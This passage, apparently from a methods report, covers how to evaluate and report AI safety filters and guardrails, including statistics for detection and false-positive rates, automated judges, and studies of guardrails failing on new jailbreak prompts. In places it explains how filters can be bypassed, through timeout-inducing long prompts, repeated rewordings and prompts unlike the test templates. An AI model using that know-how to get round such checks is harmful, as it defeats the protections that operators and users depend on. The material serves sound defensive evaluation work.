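Reuel and colleagues applied it to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. The total is 101,843 in the abstract and 101,955 in the body, a difference too small to affect the findings. To assess reproducibility, they counted each combination of model, benchmark and metric as one entry. Of 50,461 entries, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. On 180 model-benchmark pairs with scores from both developers and outsiders, developers' results included none of the basic settings on average, while outsiders' results included 16.6% of them.

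Median completeness was 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. This figure is low partly because the collection was incomplete. Much of the documentation comes from automatically generated benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. For the others, the information may exist in a paper that the software had not processed. Similarly, a leaderboard can omit a temperature setting that the original publication reports. The audit is therefore good evidence that people who look up a score usually don't find these details beside it, but weaker evidence that nobody ever published them.

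For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, all the results came from one party. Several organisations reported the same metric in 181 groups, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the results differed by more than the 5% threshold. These groups are a tiny and possibly unusual part of the collection, so the figure does not mean that half of all results disagree. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party.

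Readers can't check a result when a field is missing, but the result may still be correct. A developer may have run a careful test and forgotten to publish the temperature, and o3's 59% was a valid score for the version of the test that OpenAI used. The sensible response is to ask for the field and avoid any conclusion that depends on it until it arrives.

None of these percentages describes safety tools. Temperature applies to a filter that uses a language model to produce a verdict, but not to one that only calculates a score. The idea of a minimum set of fields for a rerun still applies to safety tools. For the invented filter, that set would include the version, the threshold and the test prompts.

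### What to publish and what to withhold

The US standards agency, NIST, has a draft called AI 800-2 on automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft appeared on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It sets out voluntary practices in three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

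The AI 800-2 draft was probably still current in July 2026, when government bodies from nine countries and the European Union linked to it in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). In November, NIST asked for comments on SP 2400-801, a separate draft on how much AI helps people carry out tasks. It covers a different kind of test, so it is not a final version of AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February as the deadline for comments.

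The network's guidance builds on AI 800-2 but excludes tests of safeguards, in which testers try to get past a system's protections. A filter's developer needs these tests most, but two practices in the guidance are still useful for filters. Evaluators who use software to grade answers should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators should also record any changes they make to the test between trial runs, why they made them, and how the changes affected the results. A filter's developer could keep the same record for every change to the threshold.

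Members of the network have also written a series of shorter posts. The Canadian one, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes from the federal industry department and treats openness as the default. At a minimum, ISED wants evaluators to publish:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to
- the method
- the exact system and its settings
- the limitations, including statistical uncertainty
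- any conflicts of interest

Conflicts of interest are especially relevant to safety tools because the company selling a filter is often the one that tested it.

ISED also names three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, findings that would help attackers, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. It distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as government institutes, and from the system's developer, who may need full details to fix a weakness. When evaluators withhold a dataset, they should still explain how they built and checked it, and they can add invented examples.

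The 20 harmful prompts that got past the invented filter are a list of working attacks, but they are also the records a sceptical reader would most want to see, because the developer could have raised the detection rate by relabelling some misses as harmless. One compromise is to publish the template number, label and score for each prompt but give the text only to a trusted outside body. The developer can put a hash of the complete file in the public manifest so that this body can confirm it received the file the manifest refers to. Public readers can then recount the misses, but they have to rely on the outside body to check the labels.

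Keeping test questions off the internet can stop other companies from training on them, but it doesn't stop a filter's developer from tuning the product on test prompts it wrote itself, so someone else has to hold the prompts. ISED considers impartial outside organisations well suited to this. It says the right amount to hold back is still under debate, but thinks the share has to be large because developers can use even a partial release to generate similar training data.

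### What a safety tool has to add

STREAM's checklist has no questions about false alarms on harmless requests, delay, or what happens when the software fails. For a filter, a report needs at least five extra fields. Here they are with possible entries for the invented filter:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 0.7, chosen on separate data before the test |
| Model attached | None. The test covered prompts only, and the filter contains no language model |
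| Harmless traffic | 1,000 English requests, with their source and a count for each subject |
| Delay and cost | Typically 40 milliseconds, over 300 for the slowest 1% of requests, on stated hardware. Price per 1,000 requests |
| Behaviour on failure | Blocks the request if there is no score after 500 milliseconds. No timeouts in this test |

Developers should report the threshold first because both error rates depend on it, as the study by Ahad and colleagues showed. A developer who lets customers change the threshold should publish both rates at several settings. Otherwise a customer who raises it to reduce complaints may assume that the advertised detection rate still applies.

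"Model attached" can mean two things, and the report should cover both. One is the model the filter protects. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, most prompts drew no harmful answer from any model, so the harm a filter prevents depends heavily on what the model would have done without it. The other is a language model inside the tool. In the study by Ahad and colleagues, switching that model from Llama to Gemma changed how many unauthorised actions the guardrail flagged at the same threshold. A developer who replaces the inner model has a different tool and should test it again.

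A single false positive rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose that 900 of the invented filter's harmless prompts were about topics such as recipes and travel, and the other 100 were chemistry homework. If all 20 wrongful refusals were for homework prompts, the overall rate would still be 2%, but the filter would have refused one in five of the homework prompts. The report should therefore state where the harmless prompts came from, how many covered each subject, and whether the developer removed any difficult ones.

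Delay and cost affect safety as well as convenience. An AI agent that takes 40 steps, each with a 300-millisecond check, spends 12 seconds waiting for the filter. A customer may respond by checking only some steps or choosing a faster setting, and the published detection rate would then no longer describe that customer's system. An evidence pack should report the delay for the slowest requests separately, because an average can hide them and they are the most likely to hit a time limit.

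When a filter can't produce a score, it either blocks the request (failing closed) or lets it through (failing open). This choice can change the headline result. Suppose that 15 of the 480 blocked harmful prompts had been timeouts and that the filter failed closed. The filter would have detected only 465 of the 500 prompts, or 93%, and a customer who set it to fail open would get that lower rate. An attacker who learned that very long prompts cause timeouts could bypass that customer's filter whenever they liked.

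Other kinds of safety tool need different entries. In a harness, the inner model is often the judge, so STREAM's questions about automatic graders apply almost unchanged. How a harness behaves when it fails matters at least as much as it does for a filter, since one harness described earlier recorded every script failure as a success. For a vulnerability checker, the harmless traffic is repaired software and harmless input. A crash may be the signal the tool is meant to detect, so the report has to explain how the tool distinguishes a crash caused by the flaw from any other crash.

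### Will anyone fill in the form?

Answering twenty-eight questions and filling in five extra fields is a lot of work for a small team close to a release, and a standard is useful only if teams follow it. McCaslin and colleagues tried to reduce the effort with a three-page template. Reuel and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that new forms repeat work developers have already done for their model reports, and that documentation of this kind has not been widely adopted in the past.

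Evaluation Cards relies entirely on volunteers for one field, which records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained. At the time of the audit, nobody had filled it in for any benchmark. This is weak evidence that volunteers leave such fields empty, because the platform was new.

They extract the fields automatically. The software converts results from harnesses such as Inspect into a common format. A language model assembles the benchmark cards from public sources, and a further step checks the facts. This removes most of the typing and works even when a developer isn't interested in the standard.

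Extraction can't recover information that nobody recorded, though, and the gaps in the audit remained after the software had searched its sources. The software also can't determine from a results file whether the developer chose a threshold before or after seeing the scores. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions made before a run to other records, such as preregistration. The field for a preregistration link was also empty throughout the audit.

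Safety tools have an advantage here because their developers usually control the test software. The software can write the version, threshold, delay and number of timeouts to the per-item records during the test, so nobody has to enter them in a form. A person then has to answer only a few questions, such as where the harmless prompts came from, who paid for the test, and what result would make the developer withdraw the claim.

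## What do the measured numbers support?

Even a complete report on the invented filter has only two main results: the filter blocked 480 of 500 harmful prompts (96%) and refused 20 of 1,000 harmless ones (2%). These results describe only the 1,500 prompts tested. Customers will send different prompts, so they need to know how far the true rates could be from 96% and 2%, and what those rates would mean for their own traffic.

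### Sampling error

With another 500 prompts from the same source, the filter might have blocked 474 or 485. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this chance variation. If many teams each drew fresh prompts and computed such an interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the filter's true block rate.

The most common formula uses the measured rate p and the number of prompts n:

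p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the filter's detection rate, this gives 96% plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. But the formula works badly for small tests and for rates close to 0% or 100%. If a filter blocked 20 prompts out of 20, the margin would be zero, even though 20 prompts can't prove that it never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried the formula on simulated test results with known true rates. With 100 items per test, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is nearly as easy to compute.

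The Wilson formula, as given in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, can be split into two parts, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

- centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 480 of 500, the centre is 95.65% and the margin 1.75 points, so the interval runs from 93.9% to 97.4%. For 20 of 1,000, it runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. The second interval is only 1.8 points wide, but its upper end is more than twice its lower end. A customer with 100,000 harmless requests a day could expect between 1,300 and 3,100 wrongful refusals.

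### Ten variants of one template

Both formulas assume that every prompt is an independent draw, but the harmful prompts used to test the filter are not independent, because they are ten variants of each of 50 templates. If the filter flags one variant, it will probably flag the other nine, so those nine add less information than nine unrelated prompts would.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For m variants per template and a correlation ρ between results from the same template, the formulas are:

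- design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
- effective sample = n ÷ design effect

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. The margin grows by a factor of √5.5, from 1.7 points to about 4. With a measured rate of 96%, the common formula's upper bound then reaches 100%, so the Wilson formula is again the better choice. For a sample of 91, it gives a range of roughly 90% to 98.5%.

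Adding more variants of each template would barely increase the effective sample size. As m grows, the effective sample per template approaches 1/ρ, which is two in this case. With 100 variants of each template, a developer could advertise a test with 5,000 prompts, but its effective size would be 99.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but the developer can estimate the real correlation if the per-item records include template numbers. Two hypothetical patterns, both with a headline result of 96%, show how much the correlation matters. If the 20 missed prompts came from 20 different templates, there is no sign of clustering, and the original interval is reasonable. If they were all ten variants of each of two templates, the filter passed on 48 templates and failed on two, and the Wilson interval for 48 of 50 runs from 86.5% to 98.9%.

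Measured correlations vary widely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) computed margins with and without an adjustment for related questions on three tests of language models. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, the adjusted margin was 1.88 times as wide. That implies a correlation of about 0.28, which would give the filter a margin of 3.2 points. The adjusted margin was 3.05 times as wide on one reading test and 1.10 times as wide on another. The most extreme case is *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice that generates about 45 questions from each rule. The average correlation within a rule was 0.9, and the margin grew from 1.2 points to 7.5. None of these tests measured a filter, so they don't establish ρ for one, but they show that a developer shouldn't assume it is zero.

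Readers also need to know what the developer counted as one trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic took five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts drew a harmful answer. Readers can calculate an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer. The share of answers that were harmful would have been more useful, since users receive answers, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

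### How many flags are right?

A customer who sees the filter block a prompt may want to know how likely it is that the prompt was harmful. In the test, the filter blocked 500 prompts, of which 480 were harmful, so 96% of its flags were right. (This equals the detection rate only because the filter happened to miss as many harmful prompts as it wrongly refused harmless ones.)

The share of correct flags, also called precision, depends on the base rate, which is the share of all prompts that are harmful:

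precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

One in three test prompts was harmful. If only one in 1,000 of a customer's prompts is harmful, then 100,000 prompts include 100 harmful ones, and the filter flags 96 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless prompts, which is 1,998. Only 4.6% of the 2,094 flagged prompts are harmful. The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates, with the same error rates.

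| Harmful prompts | Correct flags per 100,000 prompts | False flags per 100,000 prompts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,600 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 960 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96 | 1,998 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

When harmful prompts are rare, a better detection rate hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, even a filter that caught every harmful prompt would be right in only 4.8% of its flags. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would instead raise that share to 32%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) reports the same effect for language models that label online content to estimate how much of it breaks the rules. When violations are rare, most of the error in that estimate comes from false positives. A customer who counted the filter's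 flags to estimate how common attacks are would likewise get 2.1% instead of 0.1%.

The filter can still be useful when most of its flags are wrong. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a flagged prompt is about 46 times as likely to be harmful as a randomly chosen one, and only four of the 97,906 prompts that get through are harmful. Whether this justifies the false flags depends on what happens after a prompt is flagged. Human reviewers would have to read about 22 flagged prompts to find one harmful one, which may be acceptable. A customer who automatically closes the accounts of flagged users would mostly punish innocent people.

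### No failures at all

Suppose that a later version of the filter blocks all of 300 new harmful prompts. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a filter that misses 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of blocking 300 independent ones in a row. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate p at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

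This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 independent prompts.

A test with no failures is weaker evidence when the failures in question are rarer. Kaur compares how probable a run of 520 prompts with no failures is under different failure rates. Such a run is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps to distinguish those rates. A test of this size can therefore support claims about common failures but not about rare, catastrophic ones.

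The rule also assumes that results are independent, in which case the 300 prompts give a bound of 1%. If the prompts were ten variants each of 30 templates, again with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample would be about 55 and the rule would give a bound of 5.5%. Kaur warns that an effective sample is only an approximation and recommends a model designed for clustered results, such as the beta-binomial, which gives a bound of about 3.4% on the same assumptions.

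The problem is more extreme with human attackers. An expert who tries 100 prompts, changing each one in response to the last failure, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial would require starting again with a different expert, or at least without the notes from the first attempt.

One skilled attempt can still be stronger evidence than many routine prompts if the developer knows how well the attackers do against a weak filter. In Kaur's illustrative example, a team of attackers would get past a weak filter 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, so a failed attack is nine times as probable with the good filter. If the team would beat the good filter 85% of the time, a failed attack is only 1.5 times as probable with the good one. Kaur therefore wants developers to run the same attack on a system known to be weak and publish the result. For a filter, this could be an old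 version with known gaps.

The bound on the miss rate applies only to prompts from the same source as the trials, however many trials there are. If a tool misses nothing in 300 trials built from the developer's own templates, that bounds its miss rate for prompts drawn from those templates. Outside attackers will look for prompts that don't resemble the templates.

### When a model does the judging

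The calculations so far have assumed the labels are right. Suppose the developer puts the filter in front of a language model, sends 1,000 attack prompts through both, and has an automated judge mark each outcome as harmful or harmless. The judge marks 40 outcomes, or 4%, as harmful. Some of those 40 will be mistakes, and the judge will have missed some harmful answers.

If the judge's own sensitivity and specificity are known, a reader can estimate the true rate. The observed rate has two parts, harmful answers that the judge catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

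observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for automated judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the observed rate of 4% corrects to (0.04 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.1%. Roughly 30 of the 40 flags were false alarms. If the specificity is 0.99 instead, the corrected rate is about 3.4%, roughly three times as high.

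The developer has to measure specificity by having people label a large enough sample of the answers. If the judge was right about 97 of 100 harmless answers, the 95% Wilson interval for its specificity runs from 91.5% to 99.0%, which includes both values in the example. Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that accounts for error in all the measured quantities. If the developer also checked the judge on 100 harmful answers and it caught 90, their interval for the true rate runs from 0% to just under 5%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 harmless answers, so the developer should have people label more of those before paying for more attacks.

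The correction can also produce an impossible negative rate if the observed rate is lower than the judge's false positive rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one product catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier with error rates close to those in the example, replaces negative results with zeros, which readers shouldn't treat as measurements.

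The formula also cannot correct for a judge that misses most failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a judge with low sensitivity flagged nothing in one batch, which left no signal to correct. A developer who reports that an automated judge found no harmful answers therefore has to show that the judge can recognise them.

Asking the same judge several times adds little because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model carried as much information as one or two independent ratings.

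A judge's measured sensitivity and specificity also apply only to the instructions it was tested with. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. One judge model used each version to rate the same answers from six language models to 400 harmful requests. The measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't establish which version is best. But because rewording the instructions can change the ratings this much, a developer who does so needs to measure the judge's error rates again. The instructions and error rates are among the most important artifacts in an evidence pack for a test harness.

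### Comparing two tools

Customers often want to know which of two filters is better. Suppose a rival filter blocks 470 of the same 500 harmful prompts, or 94%. From the two totals alone, a reader can calculate a difference of 2 points with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Per-item records allow a better comparison because they show where the filters disagreed. Suppose the invented filter caught 12 prompts the rival missed, and the rival caught two that the invented filter missed. The paired method that Miller recommends for language models reduces the margin to about 1.5 points, which is less than the 2-point difference. The reader should still check the template numbers, since all 12 prompts could be variants of two templates.

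Comparisons are harder when the results come from different tests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that published attack success rates (the share of attacks judged successful) often can't support a claim that one system is safer than another. They wrote about attacks on AI models, but the argument also applies to filters, because the share of attacks that get past a filter is also an attack success rate.

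According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing rates is meaningful only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each test measures its quantity accurately. A larger sample can't fix a comparison that fails either condition.

A comparison fails the first condition if it counts success differently for each method. One published comparison of two attack methods reported success rates of 31% and 89%. The researchers took a single answer per prompt for the first method. For the second, they generated 392 answers per prompt and counted a success if the highest-scoring answer was harmful. If each answer has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%, so much of the gap could come from the number of attempts.

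The same problem affects a filter's headline block rate. If each new wording of an attack independently has a 4% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 wordings has a 56% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are probably correlated, which would lower that figure. Even so, the share of single prompts blocked and the share of persistent attackers blocked are different measurements, and vendors may report either as "attacks blocked" on their websites.

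A judge that makes different mistakes on different systems breaks the second condition. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on systems A and B both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B. Working backwards from those figures gives the following counts for 100 attacks on each system:

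| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that truly succeeded | 50 | 50 |
| Successful attacks that the judge flagged | 38 | 45 |
| Failed attacks that the judge flagged | 8 | 15 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

System A looks safer only because the judge flags fewer of its answers, whether or not they are harmful. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% for both systems, so publishing that figure alone wouldn't reveal the problem. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are published for each system, readers can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction, which estimates that 50% of each system's answers are harmful.

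The numbers in this example are hypothetical, but judges do make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often labeled one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. Their wider argument rests on selected papers and their own experiments, and they don't count how many published comparisons fail. A ranking based on different tests, or on an unchecked judge, is therefore unproven but not necessarily wrong.

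### The wrong prompts or the wrong definition

All the intervals above reflect only chance variation in a rate measured with a particular source of prompts and a particular definition of harm. If either is wrong for the customer, a larger test will estimate that rate more precisely but won't show the rate the customer needs.

Kaur shows why a result on prompts from one source does not limit the failure rate on prompts from another. Failures could be concentrated in a kind of prompt that is very rare in the test but common in use. For example, if the invented filter's templates are all in English, the filter could block every one of them and miss every attack in Portuguese. To infer the failure rate in use from the rate in the test, the developer needs evidence that the test prompts resemble the ones the customer will receive.

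Evidence on how closely test prompts resemble real attacks is hard to get. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, using two measures of text similarity. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the real queries were ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the test sets resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

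The definition of harm can be wrong even when the prompts are realistic. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts that an earlier study had written to match the usage policies of AI companies. One was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" They also checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy from around the time of that study. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported success rates of more than 80% for attacks in this category on two OpenAI models, but many of those successes may have been answers that the policy allowed.

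A similar mistake could affect the invented filter's results. Suppose that 100 of the 500 harmful prompts were really harmless questions of this kind, and that the filter blocked all 100. With the correct labels, the filter caught 380 of 400 harmful prompts, so its detection rate is almost unchanged at 95%. It also refused 120 of 1,100 harmless prompts, so its false positive rate is 10.9%, well above the 3.1% upper end of the interval calculated from the original labels.

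## Does a score on published test data carry over to new inputs?

The invented filter's 96% score measures its performance on prompts like the ones its developer wrote. Once the developer publishes those prompts, anyone building a later filter can train it on them, so a high score on them becomes weaker evidence of how well that filter will handle new prompts. Researchers have found that some scores are much lower on new prompts than on old ones, but the reasons are harder to establish.

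### Ten guardrails on old and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, a November 2025 study by Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, compared ten openly available guardrail models, which are language models trained as filters. They came from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI, except for one community version of a Meta model. Young gave each model 1,445 prompts once each, 1,300 from published collections and 145 new. A program converted each model's output into a verdict, and accuracy was the share of prompts with the expected verdict.

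All nine tools in the published comparison did worse on the new prompts. Here are five of them:

| Tool | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

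Qwen3Guard's 33.8% is 49 correct verdicts out of 145, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 27% to 42%. The whole interval is far below 91%, so chance can't explain the drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's 6.5-point drop could be due to chance, because the margin of error on that difference is about 8.6 points.

The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts rather than 1,445, apparently because it includes 100 harmless prompts that the totals leave out. The counts for each category match the lower total and imply that the public set had 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set had 135 harmful and only 10 harmless.

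The difference in mix affects the comparison because accuracy counts both harmful and harmless prompts. A tool that refused everything would score 61.5% on the public set and 93.1% on the new one, so it would seem to improve by 32 points. Detection rates give a fairer comparison, and readers can estimate them from the published percentages. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the public set and between 29% and 36% of those in the new one, so its detection rate did fall. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set, so its detection rate may not have fallen.

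Young concludes that generalisation, not overall accuracy, should be the main measure of a guardrail. But a small fall in score between the published and new prompts is a weak reason to choose a tool that was equally poor on both. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also gave the wrong result on about a third of harmless prompts. Some of its errors came from answering the request instead of classifying it, which it did in 11.1% of its responses. Young reports elsewhere in the paper that it let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts. It also failed on more than a third of harmful prompts, apparently because the scoring program couldn't read its output as a verdict. A customer whose system blocks any request that gets no verdict would see a much higher detection rate than the paper reports.

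### A perfect score and a zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, reported an even more dramatic fall for a detector made by the security company Protect AI. They measured it with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

F1 is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for one that catches nothing. The invented filter's F1 is 0.96.

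Neves and colleagues compared GuardNet, their own detector, with the Protect AI detector. The Protect AI detector scored 1.000 on a set of 50 prompts that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from the JBB-Behaviors collection. They took this as evidence that it had memorised public examples. GuardNet scored 0.92 on the small set and 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors.

A simpler explanation is that the detector was built for a different task. It looks for prompt injections, and Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* warns that it doesn't detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safety training. JBB-Behaviors consists of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. An injection detector could reasonably flag none of them, whatever it had memorised.

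The 200 prompts were also public. *JailbreakBench* (2024) published *JBB-Behaviors*, and *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports that some of its harmful requests come from older public sets. The prompts were new to a detector only if its developer had not trained on them.

The scores have problems of their own. Neves and colleagues ranked the detectors by the best F1 that any threshold achieved on JBB-Behaviors:

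| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNet | 85% | 53% | 0.714 |
| Protect AI's detector | 0% | 1% | 0.000 |
| Any detector that flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0.667 |

The last row is a calculation, not a result from the paper. Any detector with an adjustable threshold can reach an F1 of 0.667 by setting it low enough to flag everything, so 0.000 can't be the Protect AI detector's best score. It looks like the score at a fixed threshold, while GuardNet's 0.714 is its best score after a search for the threshold on the test data. Even with that search, GuardNet scored only slightly higher than flagging everything would, and it refused more than half of the harmless requests. The figures for Llama 3.1, a general language model, are also inconsistent. Its detection rate of 91% and false positive rate of 8% imply an F1 of about 0.91, but the paper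 gives 0.807.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides better evidence that the Protect AI detector struggles with new data. Protect AI reports a detection rate of 99.74% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it hadn't used for training. In Fomin's tests on other public collections, the detector caught only 8% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails or web pages. These are much closer to the detector's purpose than the requests in JBB-Behaviors. The detector also caught none of the plain harmful requests, which fits the explanation that they were outside its scope. Fomin works for the security company Zenity and was comparing the detector with his own classifiers.

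### Why scores fall on new prompts

Contamination could explain part of Qwen3Guard's fall if its developer trained it on the public prompts. The ten tools together made errors on more than half of the prompts in Young's two large jailbreak collections, but Qwen3Guard caught at least 88% of them. It might have been trained on those collections, or it might be a better filter for that kind of attack. The account of its training data in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) mentions 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and some generated by machine, but doesn't name any public datasets, so outsiders can't check for overlap. Young acknowledges that his results can't prove contamination.

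The new prompts were also of a different kind. Young describes the public ones as openly harmful and the new ones as less explicit, and he warns that he may have favoured styles of attack he expected to succeed. The kind of prompt mattered within the public set too, so publication alone doesn't make a prompt easy. Error rates for all the tools combined were between 9% and 28% on the JailbreakBench categories, but 57% on a collection of jailbreaks from real users.

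Fomin showed that scores can drop substantially even without contamination. He gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of four language models. He then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing one. Because he did the training himself, he knew which datasets each classifier had learned from.

Fomin used AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. With one language model, AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test prompts came from a new dataset. Across the four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by 1 to 25 points. On one left-out dataset, the method caught 98.9% of the attacks with one language model and none with another.

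One reason a score might not carry over is that datasets have recognisable styles. Fomin reports that a classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and that 11 of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. A filter trained on such data could learn to recognise the source instead of the harm. Fomin doesn't claim to have proved that this happens, because removing the most suspicious signals hardly changed the results.

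A filter's score can also fall on new prompts because of how the prompts were labelled or which settings the filter used. Two people may agree that a prompt is harmful even though the filter's policy allows it. Young reports that the people who labelled his new prompts agreed strongly, with a kappa of 0.89. But ten of those prompts were chosen because they were on the border between harmful and harmless, and some of the published examples would break a company's commercial rules rather than a typical safety policy. A filter that let those through may have been working as its developer intended.

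Qwen3Guard's score also depends on how its third label, "controversial", is counted alongside safe and unsafe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, counting controversial prompts as unsafe instead of safe changed the 8B version's F1 by 12 to 15 points out of 100 on three public test sets, raising it on one and lowering it on the other two. Young doesn't explain how he counted this label. If Qwen3Guard often gave it to the less explicit prompts, his scoring rule could account for part of the fall.

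The choice of setting also affects Qwen3Guard's advertised score. The report gives the 8B version an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English test sets, using whichever setting did better on each set. With either setting fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival in the same comparison. Customers have to choose a setting before they know which prompts they will receive, so the lower figure is a better guide.

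Young's results are therefore good evidence that a high score on public prompts may not carry over to different prompts, but weak evidence about why. The explanation with the most direct support is that the two sets of prompts differ in kind, though contamination may have contributed to Qwen3Guard's unusually large drop.

### How to separate the explanations

To measure contamination, researchers need new prompts that match the old ones in kind and difficulty. The same people should label both sets without knowing which prompts are new, and the tool should have the same threshold and scoring rules throughout. Researchers also need a tool that can't have trained on the old prompts, such as a version from before their publication. Suppose that two versions of the invented filter had these detection rates:

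| | Published prompts | Matched new prompts | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version finished before publication | 96% | 94% | 2 |
| Version built after publication | 99% | 89% | 10 |

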